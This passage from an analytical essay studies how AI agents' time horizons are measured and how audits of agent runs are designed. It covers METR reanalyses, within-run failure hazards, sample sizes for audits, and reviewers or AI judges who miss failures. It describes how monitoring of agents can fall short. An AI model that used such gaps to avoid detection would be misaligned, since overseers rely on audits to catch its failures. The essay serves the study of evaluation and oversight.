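On METR's plot, a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that the rise from three minutes to 30 was much easier. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that all AI models share:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the ability of an AI model, β is a slope shared by all models, and f converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline for f, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease. The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, meaning that tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI.

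Their fuller model uses more of the statistics developed for exams. Each task's difficulty is f plus one random shift for the task's family and another for the task itself. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family tend to be similarly difficult. The model also allows repeated runs of the same task to have the same outcome more often than independent runs would.

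A flexible curve will always fit old data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested how well each predicts new data. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. One of their scores tests the horizon directly, and lower scores are better. For a 50% horizon, it counts an agent's failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and its successes on longer ones. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a shorter task counts four times as much as a success on a longer one.

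Both of their models beat the shared-slope curve, the best in Barry's tests, on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. The gains came mostly from GPT-4-era AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons for these models lie outside METR's original intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models. Barry had also tried splines without success, probably because he fitted a separate one to each AI model. Kwa had already conceded in METR's January note on the measure's limits that a spline would be better, but gave ease of understanding as one reason for not using one.

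A flat stretch below 30 minutes has little bearing on audits of current agents, but there could be another beyond 30 hours, where the data behind this analysis end. If f is flat between 40 and 80 hours, a small improvement could double the horizon almost at once, and if f is steep there, horizons could stall while agents keep improving. METR's November suite contains much longer tasks but relies mainly on estimated times for them, which makes it harder to determine the shape of f in that range.

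Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their models' ability scores (the α values) without converting them into human time. When they rescaled the scores to fit METR's axis, the result was almost identical to METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996, and matched it better than their own time horizons did. METR's line may therefore track general ability on this kind of task more faithfully than it tracks hours, which would make "time horizon" a rather awkward name. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, since none of the fits use release dates.

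### The 80% horizon

An auditor might reasonably care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one, because few people would give work to an agent that fails half the time. But the 80% horizon is less reliable. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, an agent that improves at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa wrote in METR's note that the 80% figure began as "kind of an afterthought".

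Moss raised a different objection. An 80% horizon could mean that an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or that it succeeds on 80% of all attempts at tasks of that length. Suppose an agent's odds of success on an average task are 4 to 1, or 80%, but half of the tasks are harder and divide those odds by 16, while the other half are easier and multiply them by 16. The agent will pass 20% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones, or 59% overall. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because the success rate can't exceed 100%. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel exactly, so the distinction affects the 80% horizon but not the 50% one.

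Moss argued that METR's figures describe tasks of average difficulty and therefore overstate the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten. He calculated an 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 21 minutes for an average task and 0.8 minutes across all tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

Kwa and Barry replied under the post. They said that METR never estimates the difficulty of individual tasks, so its curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks at each length and should be closer to the figure across all tasks. Moss agreed that he had been wrong about what METR's method measures, though he thought it matches neither definition exactly. Barry had also built a Bayesian model, and its 80% horizons for the best models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in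 difficulty.

That explanation seems likelier, but the disagreement is still large. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's two definitions gave about 110 and 5 minutes. Moss came to think that estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on starting assumptions. The published figure is therefore not a reliable way to predict how many of an auditor's 40-minute runs will fail. A few dozen runs on the auditor's own tasks would be more informative.

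### Tasks outside the suite

All of these reanalyses take METR's tasks as given. Real work tends to be messier, and in the 2025 paper each additional kind of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Near 50%, that drop multiplies the odds of success by about 0.72 and, if β = 1, shortens the horizon by the same factor. A task with six more kinds of messiness than METR's average would then have a horizon about a seventh as long. This is an extrapolation, since no task in that suite was so messy, but it suggests that ordinary messiness could affect the horizon more than any choice of curve.

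Automatic scoring also leaves out much of what people want from finished work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that when METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, they rejected about half of it for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If maintainers rejected half of all passing code at every task length, there would be no 50% horizon for acceptable code, because even an agent that passed every test would have only half its work accepted.

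That result overstates the problem in practice, because maintainers also reject code written by people, and an agent can often fix what a reviewer objects to. A fair comparison would put human and AI code through the same review. Still, the result shows that a time horizon based on passing tests can be very different from one based on maintainers accepting the code, and an audit that reuses the tests will miss the same failures they do.

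In some kinds of work, human time may not be a good measure of difficulty. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but it also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between price and success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should reflect the hours it takes, and Kwa doesn't know why the correlation is missing. Nguyen and Fithian cite two other studies that found only a weak link between human time and AI success, one by Kwa and a colleague on understanding videos and one by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically useful tasks. If success hardly depends on task length, the curve is nearly flat, and the task length at which it crosses 50% means very little.

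METR has also compared trends across several domains and found rapid growth in many of them. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI news publication, objects that the benchmarks in this comparison share the weaknesses of METR's suite. Many rely on guessed human times, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The objection is fair in that agreement among benchmarks with the same faults is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests. But the agreement does make it unlikely that the growth comes from a peculiarity of METR's suite.

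Training may explain part of the gap between models' performance on benchmarks and in ordinary work. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, works best where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America. METR's suite consists largely of tasks that can be checked this way. Kwa writes in METR's note that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. Models could therefore improve rapidly on such a suite while improving more slowly at other work.

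### What companies see on their own tasks

Data from inside AI companies give a more direct test of how time horizons hold up in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. The agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That would put their 50% horizon on this work at around two to four hours. In an update the same week, METR credited the best models with tasks that take about 40 hours, which is at least ten times longer if both figures refer to a success rate of roughly 50%.

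AI agents' success varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. An average over all such tasks is a poor guide to success on any one of them. A company that monitors both kinds of work equally closely will waste effort on the checks or miss failures in the code.

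Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons and finds a wider gap. He calculates that METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when the internal horizons are compared with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available in September. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

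Naam estimated the METR side of these ratios by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons. METR did not measure it. His ratio of 33 is still plausible, but the ratio of 133 looks too high. If 40 hours is a 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in METR's 2025 paper, the latter would be eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

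Comparing horizons at 80% success also magnifies differences unrelated to an agent's ability. For example, a researcher may ask for something impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of real requests can't be done, an agent must pass 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. With β = 1, the impossible requests make its 80% horizon a quarter as long, but shorten its 50% horizon by only about 30%. Errors in the estimated human times flatten the curve further. Real work may well be much harder for agents than METR's tasks, but part of a 33-fold gap probably comes from how people choose and time the tasks.

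Naam also argues that METR's trend fails in real work, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Slower growth, if it lasts, would matter more than a gap in level between the two horizons. But at METR's current rate, a horizon should only slightly more than double in four months, and one change in the mix of tasks that researchers delegate could hide growth of that size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September, reports that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. So agents are improving at real research tasks, but nobody has yet shown that they are improving as fast as METR's trend predicts.

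Google's evidence is less specific. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety and security report on that model, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where Google has automated parts of the work. This is consistent with short time horizons on real tasks, but also with long ones if computing power or human decisions are holding the research back.

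The September data also show that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. METR's agents work alone, so many of those successes wouldn't count by its standard. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern" able to handle some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, but it defines the intern as working under human direction.

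OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, so its success rate has the weaknesses of any audit. The rate excludes tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. These are probably not a random sample, since open-ended work is harder to check than a failed test. If a fifth of runs were uncertain, a reported success rate of 50% could mean a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

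## Whether the risk of failure changes during a run

A time-horizon curve shows how often an agent finishes tasks of different lengths. An auditor who can read only part of a run also needs to know when failure is most likely. The hazard is the rate of failure at a given point in a run, assuming none has occurred so far. If the hazard falls during a run, the early steps need the most attention, and an agent that has got through the first hour is fairly likely to get through the second. If it rises, the risk is highest at the end of a long run. Researchers have used METR's data to argue for constant, falling and rising hazards, and the time-horizon curve alone is compatible with all three.

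### A half-life for agents

The simplest possibility is that the hazard is constant, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed. An agent then has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time rather than the agent's own running time. Its success rate halves whenever the task grows by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive sample decays, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

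p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a 50% horizon of one working day. It has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If it completes Monday's work, its chance on Tuesday is still 50%, because under a constant hazard past success doesn't change future risk.

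An agent would behave this way if every task consisted of many small parts, each with an independent chance of failure, and failing any part meant failing the task. Ord found that the curve matched METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two, although he did not run a formal comparison. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would therefore predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

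Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and κ, the shape, sets the direction of change. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls if κ is lower and rises if it is higher. Hamilton's estimates were near 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, different shapes give these success rates:

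| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Hamilton's results persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a half-life after all, as he wrote in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since the Weibull curve has an extra parameter. Newer models had lower hazards at every length, but the shape parameter had barely changed over the years.

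He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's shape was like those of other agents, because its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon had led him to expect a shape closer to the human one. He also warned that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. For the agent in the table, the 99% horizon is nearly nine minutes if κ = 1 and about half a minute if κ = 0.6.

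### Why a mixture of tasks looks like falling risk

Like METR's own curve, all of these fits compare different tasks and don't follow the risk from hour to hour within one run.

The measured risk of failure can fall from hour to hour even when the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks (the average of 90% and 50%), 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Treating these rates as a single survival curve gives a 30% risk of failure in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The calculated risk falls because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by the later hours, leaving mainly easy ones.

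Demographers have known about this effect for decades. They call an individual's unobserved susceptibility frailty, and a population's death rate can fall with age simply because its frailest members die first. Ord had mentioned the problem in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao works out how much it matters for time horizons, using a model in which frailty is the unobserved difficulty of a task:

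p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here Z is a task's frailty and k is the shape of the hazard within that task. Zhao proves that if success across tasks follows METR's logistic curve with slope β, then k can take any value of β or more. The slope of about 0.86 implied by METR's 2025 results is therefore compatible with a slightly falling, constant or steeply rising hazard. Similarly, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but all had constant hazards, the usual Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

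This removes the main reason for Ord's change of view, because mixed difficulty would push every model's fitted shape parameter below 1. It doesn't show that the hazard is constant or rising. Testing more tasks of the same kind would not resolve the question, since Zhao's result holds even for a perfectly measured curve.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide the missing information, because two runs of the same task share the same difficulty. If the runs are otherwise independent, the chance that both succeed at a given task is p²:

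p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two ten-hour tasks as at one 20-hour task.

Zhao illustrates this with a curve whose slope is 0.8. At the 50% horizon, the chance that two runs both succeed is 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)). For a horizon of ten hours, this gives:

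| Hazard within a task | Shape k | Length at which one run succeeds as often as two ten-hour runs | Chance that both ten-hour runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 23.8 hours | 33.3% |
| Constant | 1 | 20 hours | 36.5% |
| Rising | 2 | 14.1 hours | 43.1% |

The three cases produce exactly the same curve for single runs. If the hazard rises within each task, success at any one task drops steeply once the task passes a certain length. In that case, the overall curve can be as shallow as METR's only if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and two runs of the same task will then usually end the same way.

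The differences are small, though. Even if the single-run curve were known exactly, distinguishing 33.3% from 36.5% by two standard errors would take roughly 900 tasks near the horizon with two runs each, and distinguishing 36.5% from 43.1% would take about 200. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. More runs per task would help only up to a point, because they don't add new tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the distribution of difficulty, Z, is the same for short and long tasks, and that the outcomes of two runs are related only through the task. If METR starts several runs together and a server fault makes them all fail, their outcomes will match more often, and the hazard will appear to rise.

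Zhao applied the method to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, the 95% interval indicated a rising hazard. The estimate of the shape parameter k for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. An anonymous paper that Zhao cites also found shape parameters above 1 after correcting for difficulty, but it used the same METR data.

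These results are fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. Zhao also compared only runs started at different times, to reduce the effect of shared faults. Five of the ten models had enough data for this comparison, and three of those still showed a rising hazard. That finding also depends on an assumption that METR's data can't test.

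### Whether the start of a long task is harder

An analyst who treats success on longer tasks as survival further into a run has to assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same part done alone. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It could easily be false, because an agent with a larger project may have to search more files from the first step.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of short tasks and 60% of tasks twice as long. If the prefix assumption holds, 90% of the longer runs have not failed by the halfway point, and only two thirds of those succeed in the second half, so the hazard rises. But if the extra length makes every step harder, the agent might have a 77% chance of getting through each half. The success rate would still be 60%, but the hazard would not rise. Zhao proves that no analysis of final outcomes can distinguish these explanations, except in special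 cases such as when longer tasks have higher success rates.

Zhao therefore tested the assumption directly. In each task, the model had to take a starting number, multiply it by the next number in one list, add the next number in a second list, and repeat. The 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, and a program could check every step. Each experiment used 100 new tasks with eight runs at each length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode on. The fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and doubled the lengths, because that model made almost no mistakes in 24 steps.

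Both models did worse on the same steps when those steps belonged to a longer task:

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Drop in success on the shared steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points | 10.7–20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points | 9.8–18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points | 8.3–17.6 |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points | 5.1–14.1 |
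| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points | 26.0–36.7 |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended at step 24, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the recommended settings, most of the difference appeared in steps 19 to 24, where 1.8% of runs with no earlier mistake failed if the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% failed if it continued.

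To find the cause, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, more than the total drop of 9.5 points. Asking for more results lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The test also added a sentence telling the model where to stop, which appeared to offset part of the loss by raising success 3.3 points. On gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for 16.9 points (54%) of the 31.5-point drop, and asking for more results accounted for 11.4 points.

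The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, so an overfull context window can't explain this. The model may have found it harder to pick the right entry from a longer list, or it may have made more mistakes because it wrote 42% more text. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

The hazard also rose within the longer runs for at least some tasks, though not necessarily for most of them or at every step. If it had been constant or falling, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot it was, on average, 49.5 percentage points below that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the equivalent shortfall over 96 steps was 13.2 points. This check compares two points in the same runs, so it doesn't need the prefix assumption.

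The rise in the failure rate was at least partly reversible. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the model failed about as often as it did on short tasks. Splitting a long job into separately checked parts might therefore reduce the risk of failure as well as make the job easier to audit, if someone can verify the intermediate results.

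Zhao fixed the plans and main analyses for all four experiments before seeing the results, but kept the dated records privately instead of filing them with an outside registry. The drop is large and consistent enough that the lack of outside registration hardly matters. A more serious limitation is that both models are small and the arithmetic involves no tools, no exploration and no chance to learn from the environment. The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly, but they don't measure how badly it fails on METR's tasks. Since longer real projects usually come with more material to search, the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

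### How one mistake leads to another

A hazard describes only the first failure. Once an agent has made a mistake, its risk may change for a different reason. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with another deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each common word in a set. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

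Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. By comparison, if each turn were independently correct with the same probability a, a model would have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(a) turns without error, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

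Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a completely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the researchers inserted more wrong answers, the models became less accurate, even those with hundreds of billions of parameters. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its own previous output contains mistakes.

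Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. This is reassuring for audits of current agents, most of which reason in this way, but Zhao's models also reasoned and still did worse on longer tasks. The results are compatible because Zhao measured the risk of a first error, before the model has any wrong answers of its own to imitate. Reasoning may stop one error from causing the next without making longer inputs easier to handle.

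Sinha and colleagues also looked for similar behavior in annotated failures from more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that it occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). They searched for annotations that described agents repeating or building on earlier mistakes, so these figures show how common the pattern is, but not that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

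The same problem affects a figure that Wang and colleagues cite for a coding agent using GPT-4. The agent eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its file edits, but at only 57.2% of those it had already got wrong once. A failed edit may confuse the agent, or the file may simply be difficult, which would be frailty at the level of a single edit. Only an experiment that plants the error, like the one by Sinha and colleagues, can separate the two explanations.

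A more recent experiment suggests that a single hazard is too crude even for a very simple task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process 400 records while keeping a count, adding two numbers from each record, and recognising records it had seen before. Over 8,000 steps the model never miscounted, and its errors in processing each record rose only slightly, if at all. But its hazard of errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards.

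The errors behind that rise were mostly false alarms, along with failures to recognise records from 150 or 300 steps before, which could only occur late in the run. The model missed recent duplicates no more often late in the run than early on, so the rise doesn't mean it was getting worse at recognising duplicates in general. An auditor might therefore expect more late failures in work that depends on remembering early details than in work where each step is self-contained.

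The model's count was reliable only when nothing disturbed it. The model lost count in all 20 runs when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. When Serval instead changed one past count by ten, the model continued from the wrong number every time. A reminder of the correct number before each record corrected the count within two steps. The agent in the Alex Turner run similarly carried its false assumption forward.

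Whether such an error ruins a run depends on how quickly the agent corrects it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. If the agent never corrects its errors, about 10% of runs survive for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error, about 60% do. In this model the hazard starts at zero because the agent has to make an error before it can fail. If the agent can recover, the hazard then rises and levels off.

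### When real runs go wrong

Studies of coding agents generally find that failures start early. The largest, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models on tasks in a computer terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. The failed runs had a median of 27 steps. The decisive error, which eventually caused the failure, came at a median of step 7. The median was about step 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered and about step 16 for the first visible sign of trouble.

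In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository.

Even a constant hazard produces more failures early in a run than late, because more runs have yet to fail at the beginning, so early failures alone do not show that the hazard falls. About two thirds of the runs in this study failed. At that failure rate, if every run had lasted 27 steps with a constant hazard, the median failure would have come at about step 10, not far from the observed step 7. Tasks that the agent could not do from the start could explain the remaining difference, and the annotators attributed 24% of the decisive errors to missing knowledge.

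Errors are also common in successful runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, typically within five steps. The hazard of making any error is therefore quite different from the hazard of making one that ruins the run, and a reviewer who stops at the first error will often have found a harmless one.

Identifying the decisive error is also a judgment made in hindsight. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoided such judgments by measuring how an agent's chance of success changed during a run. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, restored the computer to its state after various steps, and let the agent continue many times from each one. If the agent succeeds in half of the continuations from step 10 but none from step 11, it lost the task at step 11. Mapping one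 failed run took an average of 331 continuations.

The main agent's chance of success fell most sharply at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and a second agent's at 27%. In 35 of the main agent's 47 failed runs, the sharpest drop came no later than its first code edit, usually when it read something and settled on a wrong explanation of the fault. Only 17 of the 47 runs lost most of their chance of success in one abrupt drop. In the other 30 it declined over several steps, so there may be no exact moment of failure to identify.

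These runs all came from tasks that the agent solved between two and six times out of eight, so the early losses can't be explained by tasks the agent could never solve. This makes these runs better evidence than the annotated failures. Of the 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 every time and 28 never, which shows how much tasks differ. But the study covered only failed runs, and agents often keep working after they have lost any real chance of success, which makes the loss look earlier as a fraction of the run. The continuations also had only the steps remaining from the original run, and 31% of the continuations ran out of steps, so some of the measured decline comes from having fewer steps left rather than from a mistake.

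The early losses in coding and the late errors in arithmetic probably reflect different kinds of work. A programmer has to diagnose a fault before fixing it, and a wrong diagnosis can waste all the work that follows. Zhao's arithmetic requires no diagnosis, but every step is another chance to make an error. A long project contains both kinds of work, and its hazard may rise each time the agent starts on an unfamiliar part.

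No one yet knows how the hazard changes over days of work. The failed terminal runs had a median of 27 steps, and runs by Shen and colleagues' main agent averaged 61. An agent may need far more for a task that takes a person a week. These studies also measured task failure, not damage. Most damage requires a change to an outside system, so in coding, the steps most likely to cause damage may come later than those most likely to make the task fail.

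Benchmark developers could learn more about whether risk changes during a run with little extra effort. Zhao suggests building tasks in short and long versions that begin identically, and recording whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint that both versions share. Comparing the two would show whether the opening becomes harder when more work follows. Later checkpoints in the long version would show whether the risk then rises or falls.

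## How many runs an audit must review

An auditor who reads whole runs doesn't need to know when in a run failures tend to occur, only how many runs contain one. Suppose a fraction p of an agent's runs contain a failure, and the auditor reads n runs chosen at random. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of reading at least one run with a failure is therefore:

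1 − (1 − p)^n

To have at least a 95% chance of including a failed run, an audit must review at least log(0.05)/log(1 − p) randomly chosen runs, where p is the probability that a run fails. That is 299 runs if the agent fails 1% of the time and 2,995 if it fails 0.1% of the time.

The formula applies only if the auditor samples from all the runs that the conclusion will cover, not just those a filter has flagged. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that when a filter selects documents for review, checking only the selected documents, however many there are, can't put any useful limit on what the filter missed.

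### What a clean sample rules out

An auditor who finds no failures in n runs can use the same formula in reverse to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 300 runs with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at this confidence level.

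Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule gives an upper limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that treating this limit as an estimate can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The opposite mistake is to treat a clean sample as proof of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gave a harmful answer to one such request in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on the whole set.

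If the auditor finds failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces the rule of three. For k failures in n runs, the bound is the highest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur at least 5% of the time. For 299 runs, it is 1.0% with no failures, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call such bounds exact because they come from binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. The bound tends to be slightly higher than 95% confidence requires.

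An auditor who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1% while tolerating one failure needs to review 473 runs, and must choose that number in advance. Suppose the auditor instead plans to review 299 runs, finds one failure, and then extends the sample to 473 in the hope of finding no more. If the true failure rate is 1%, extending the sample this way raises the probability of passing the agent from 5.0% to 7.6%.

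Continuous monitoring makes the problem much worse. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. All the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the audits. The paper also tested a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to stay valid however often the auditor checks them. All of its intervals contained the true rate in 99.5% of the audits, but its final interval was wider on average than the ordinary one.

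Comparing two agents' failure rates takes far more runs than setting an upper limit on one agent's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer therefore needs much more evidence to claim that an update halved the failure rate than to claim that the rate is below 1%.

Kaur also argues that critics of safety tests give clean results too little credit. If the failure rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean trials favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure in 520 trials would still favor it by about seven to one, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. This argument about rates is sound, but if the failure is a deleted customer database, a single case may matter more to the auditor than the rate.

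### Reviewers who miss failures

So far the reviewer has noticed every failure. If the recognition rate is s, a randomly chosen run contains a failure that the reviewer notices with probability ps, so ps replaces p in the formula. With a failure rate of 1%, the sample needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one failure grows as follows:

| Recognition rate | Runs to review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
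| 90% | 332 |
| 70% | 427 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

The last row matches the checker in Khurdi's test that caught two of 20 damaging runs.

For a sample that looks clean, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit on the failure rate by the recognition rate. If reviewers recognize 70% of failures, the upper limit after 299 apparently clean runs is 1.4% instead of 1.0%. False alarms can only make this limit more cautious. The method assumes a minimum recognition rate that holds for every failure. Using an average is less safe because reviewers could reach 70% by always catching obvious failures and never catching subtle ones. A clean audit would then provide no evidence about the subtle failures.

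False alarms matter more when the auditor wants to estimate the failure rate. If reviewers wrongly flag a fraction f of clean runs, the share of runs they flag is:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected failure rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and reviewers flag 70% of the failed runs and wrongly flag 2% of the others. They will flag 2.68% of all runs, and about three quarters of the flags will be false. The correction recovers the 1% failure rate only if the auditor knows the false-flag rate, f, accurately. If f is 2.5% but the auditor assumes 2%, the corrected failure rate is 1.7%.

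A reviewer's error rates can also depend on features of the trace, such as its length, so rates measured on one agent's runs may be wrong for another's. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and an AI judge whose error rates varied in this way. They corrected every agent's success rate using the judge's average error rates on a separate set of traces. The corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points, and they did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 attempts.

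Having people check a random sample of each agent's own runs reduced the largest bias to less than 0.3 points. In its simplest form, the method takes the AI judge's failure rate across all runs and adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts in the sample. Suppose the judge marks 2% of all runs as failures. In a random sample of 500, people find eight failures that the judge missed and three false alarms. The net difference is five runs, or 1%, so the estimate becomes 3%. This works even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the human verdicts are correct.

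Finding rare failures still requires people to review many runs, though. In another of their simulations, people checked 12% of the runs and the typical error was about two percentage points. That error is small enough for estimating a success rate near 50%, but too large for telling whether 1% or 0.1% of runs do damage.

### Short and long tasks at equal reading cost

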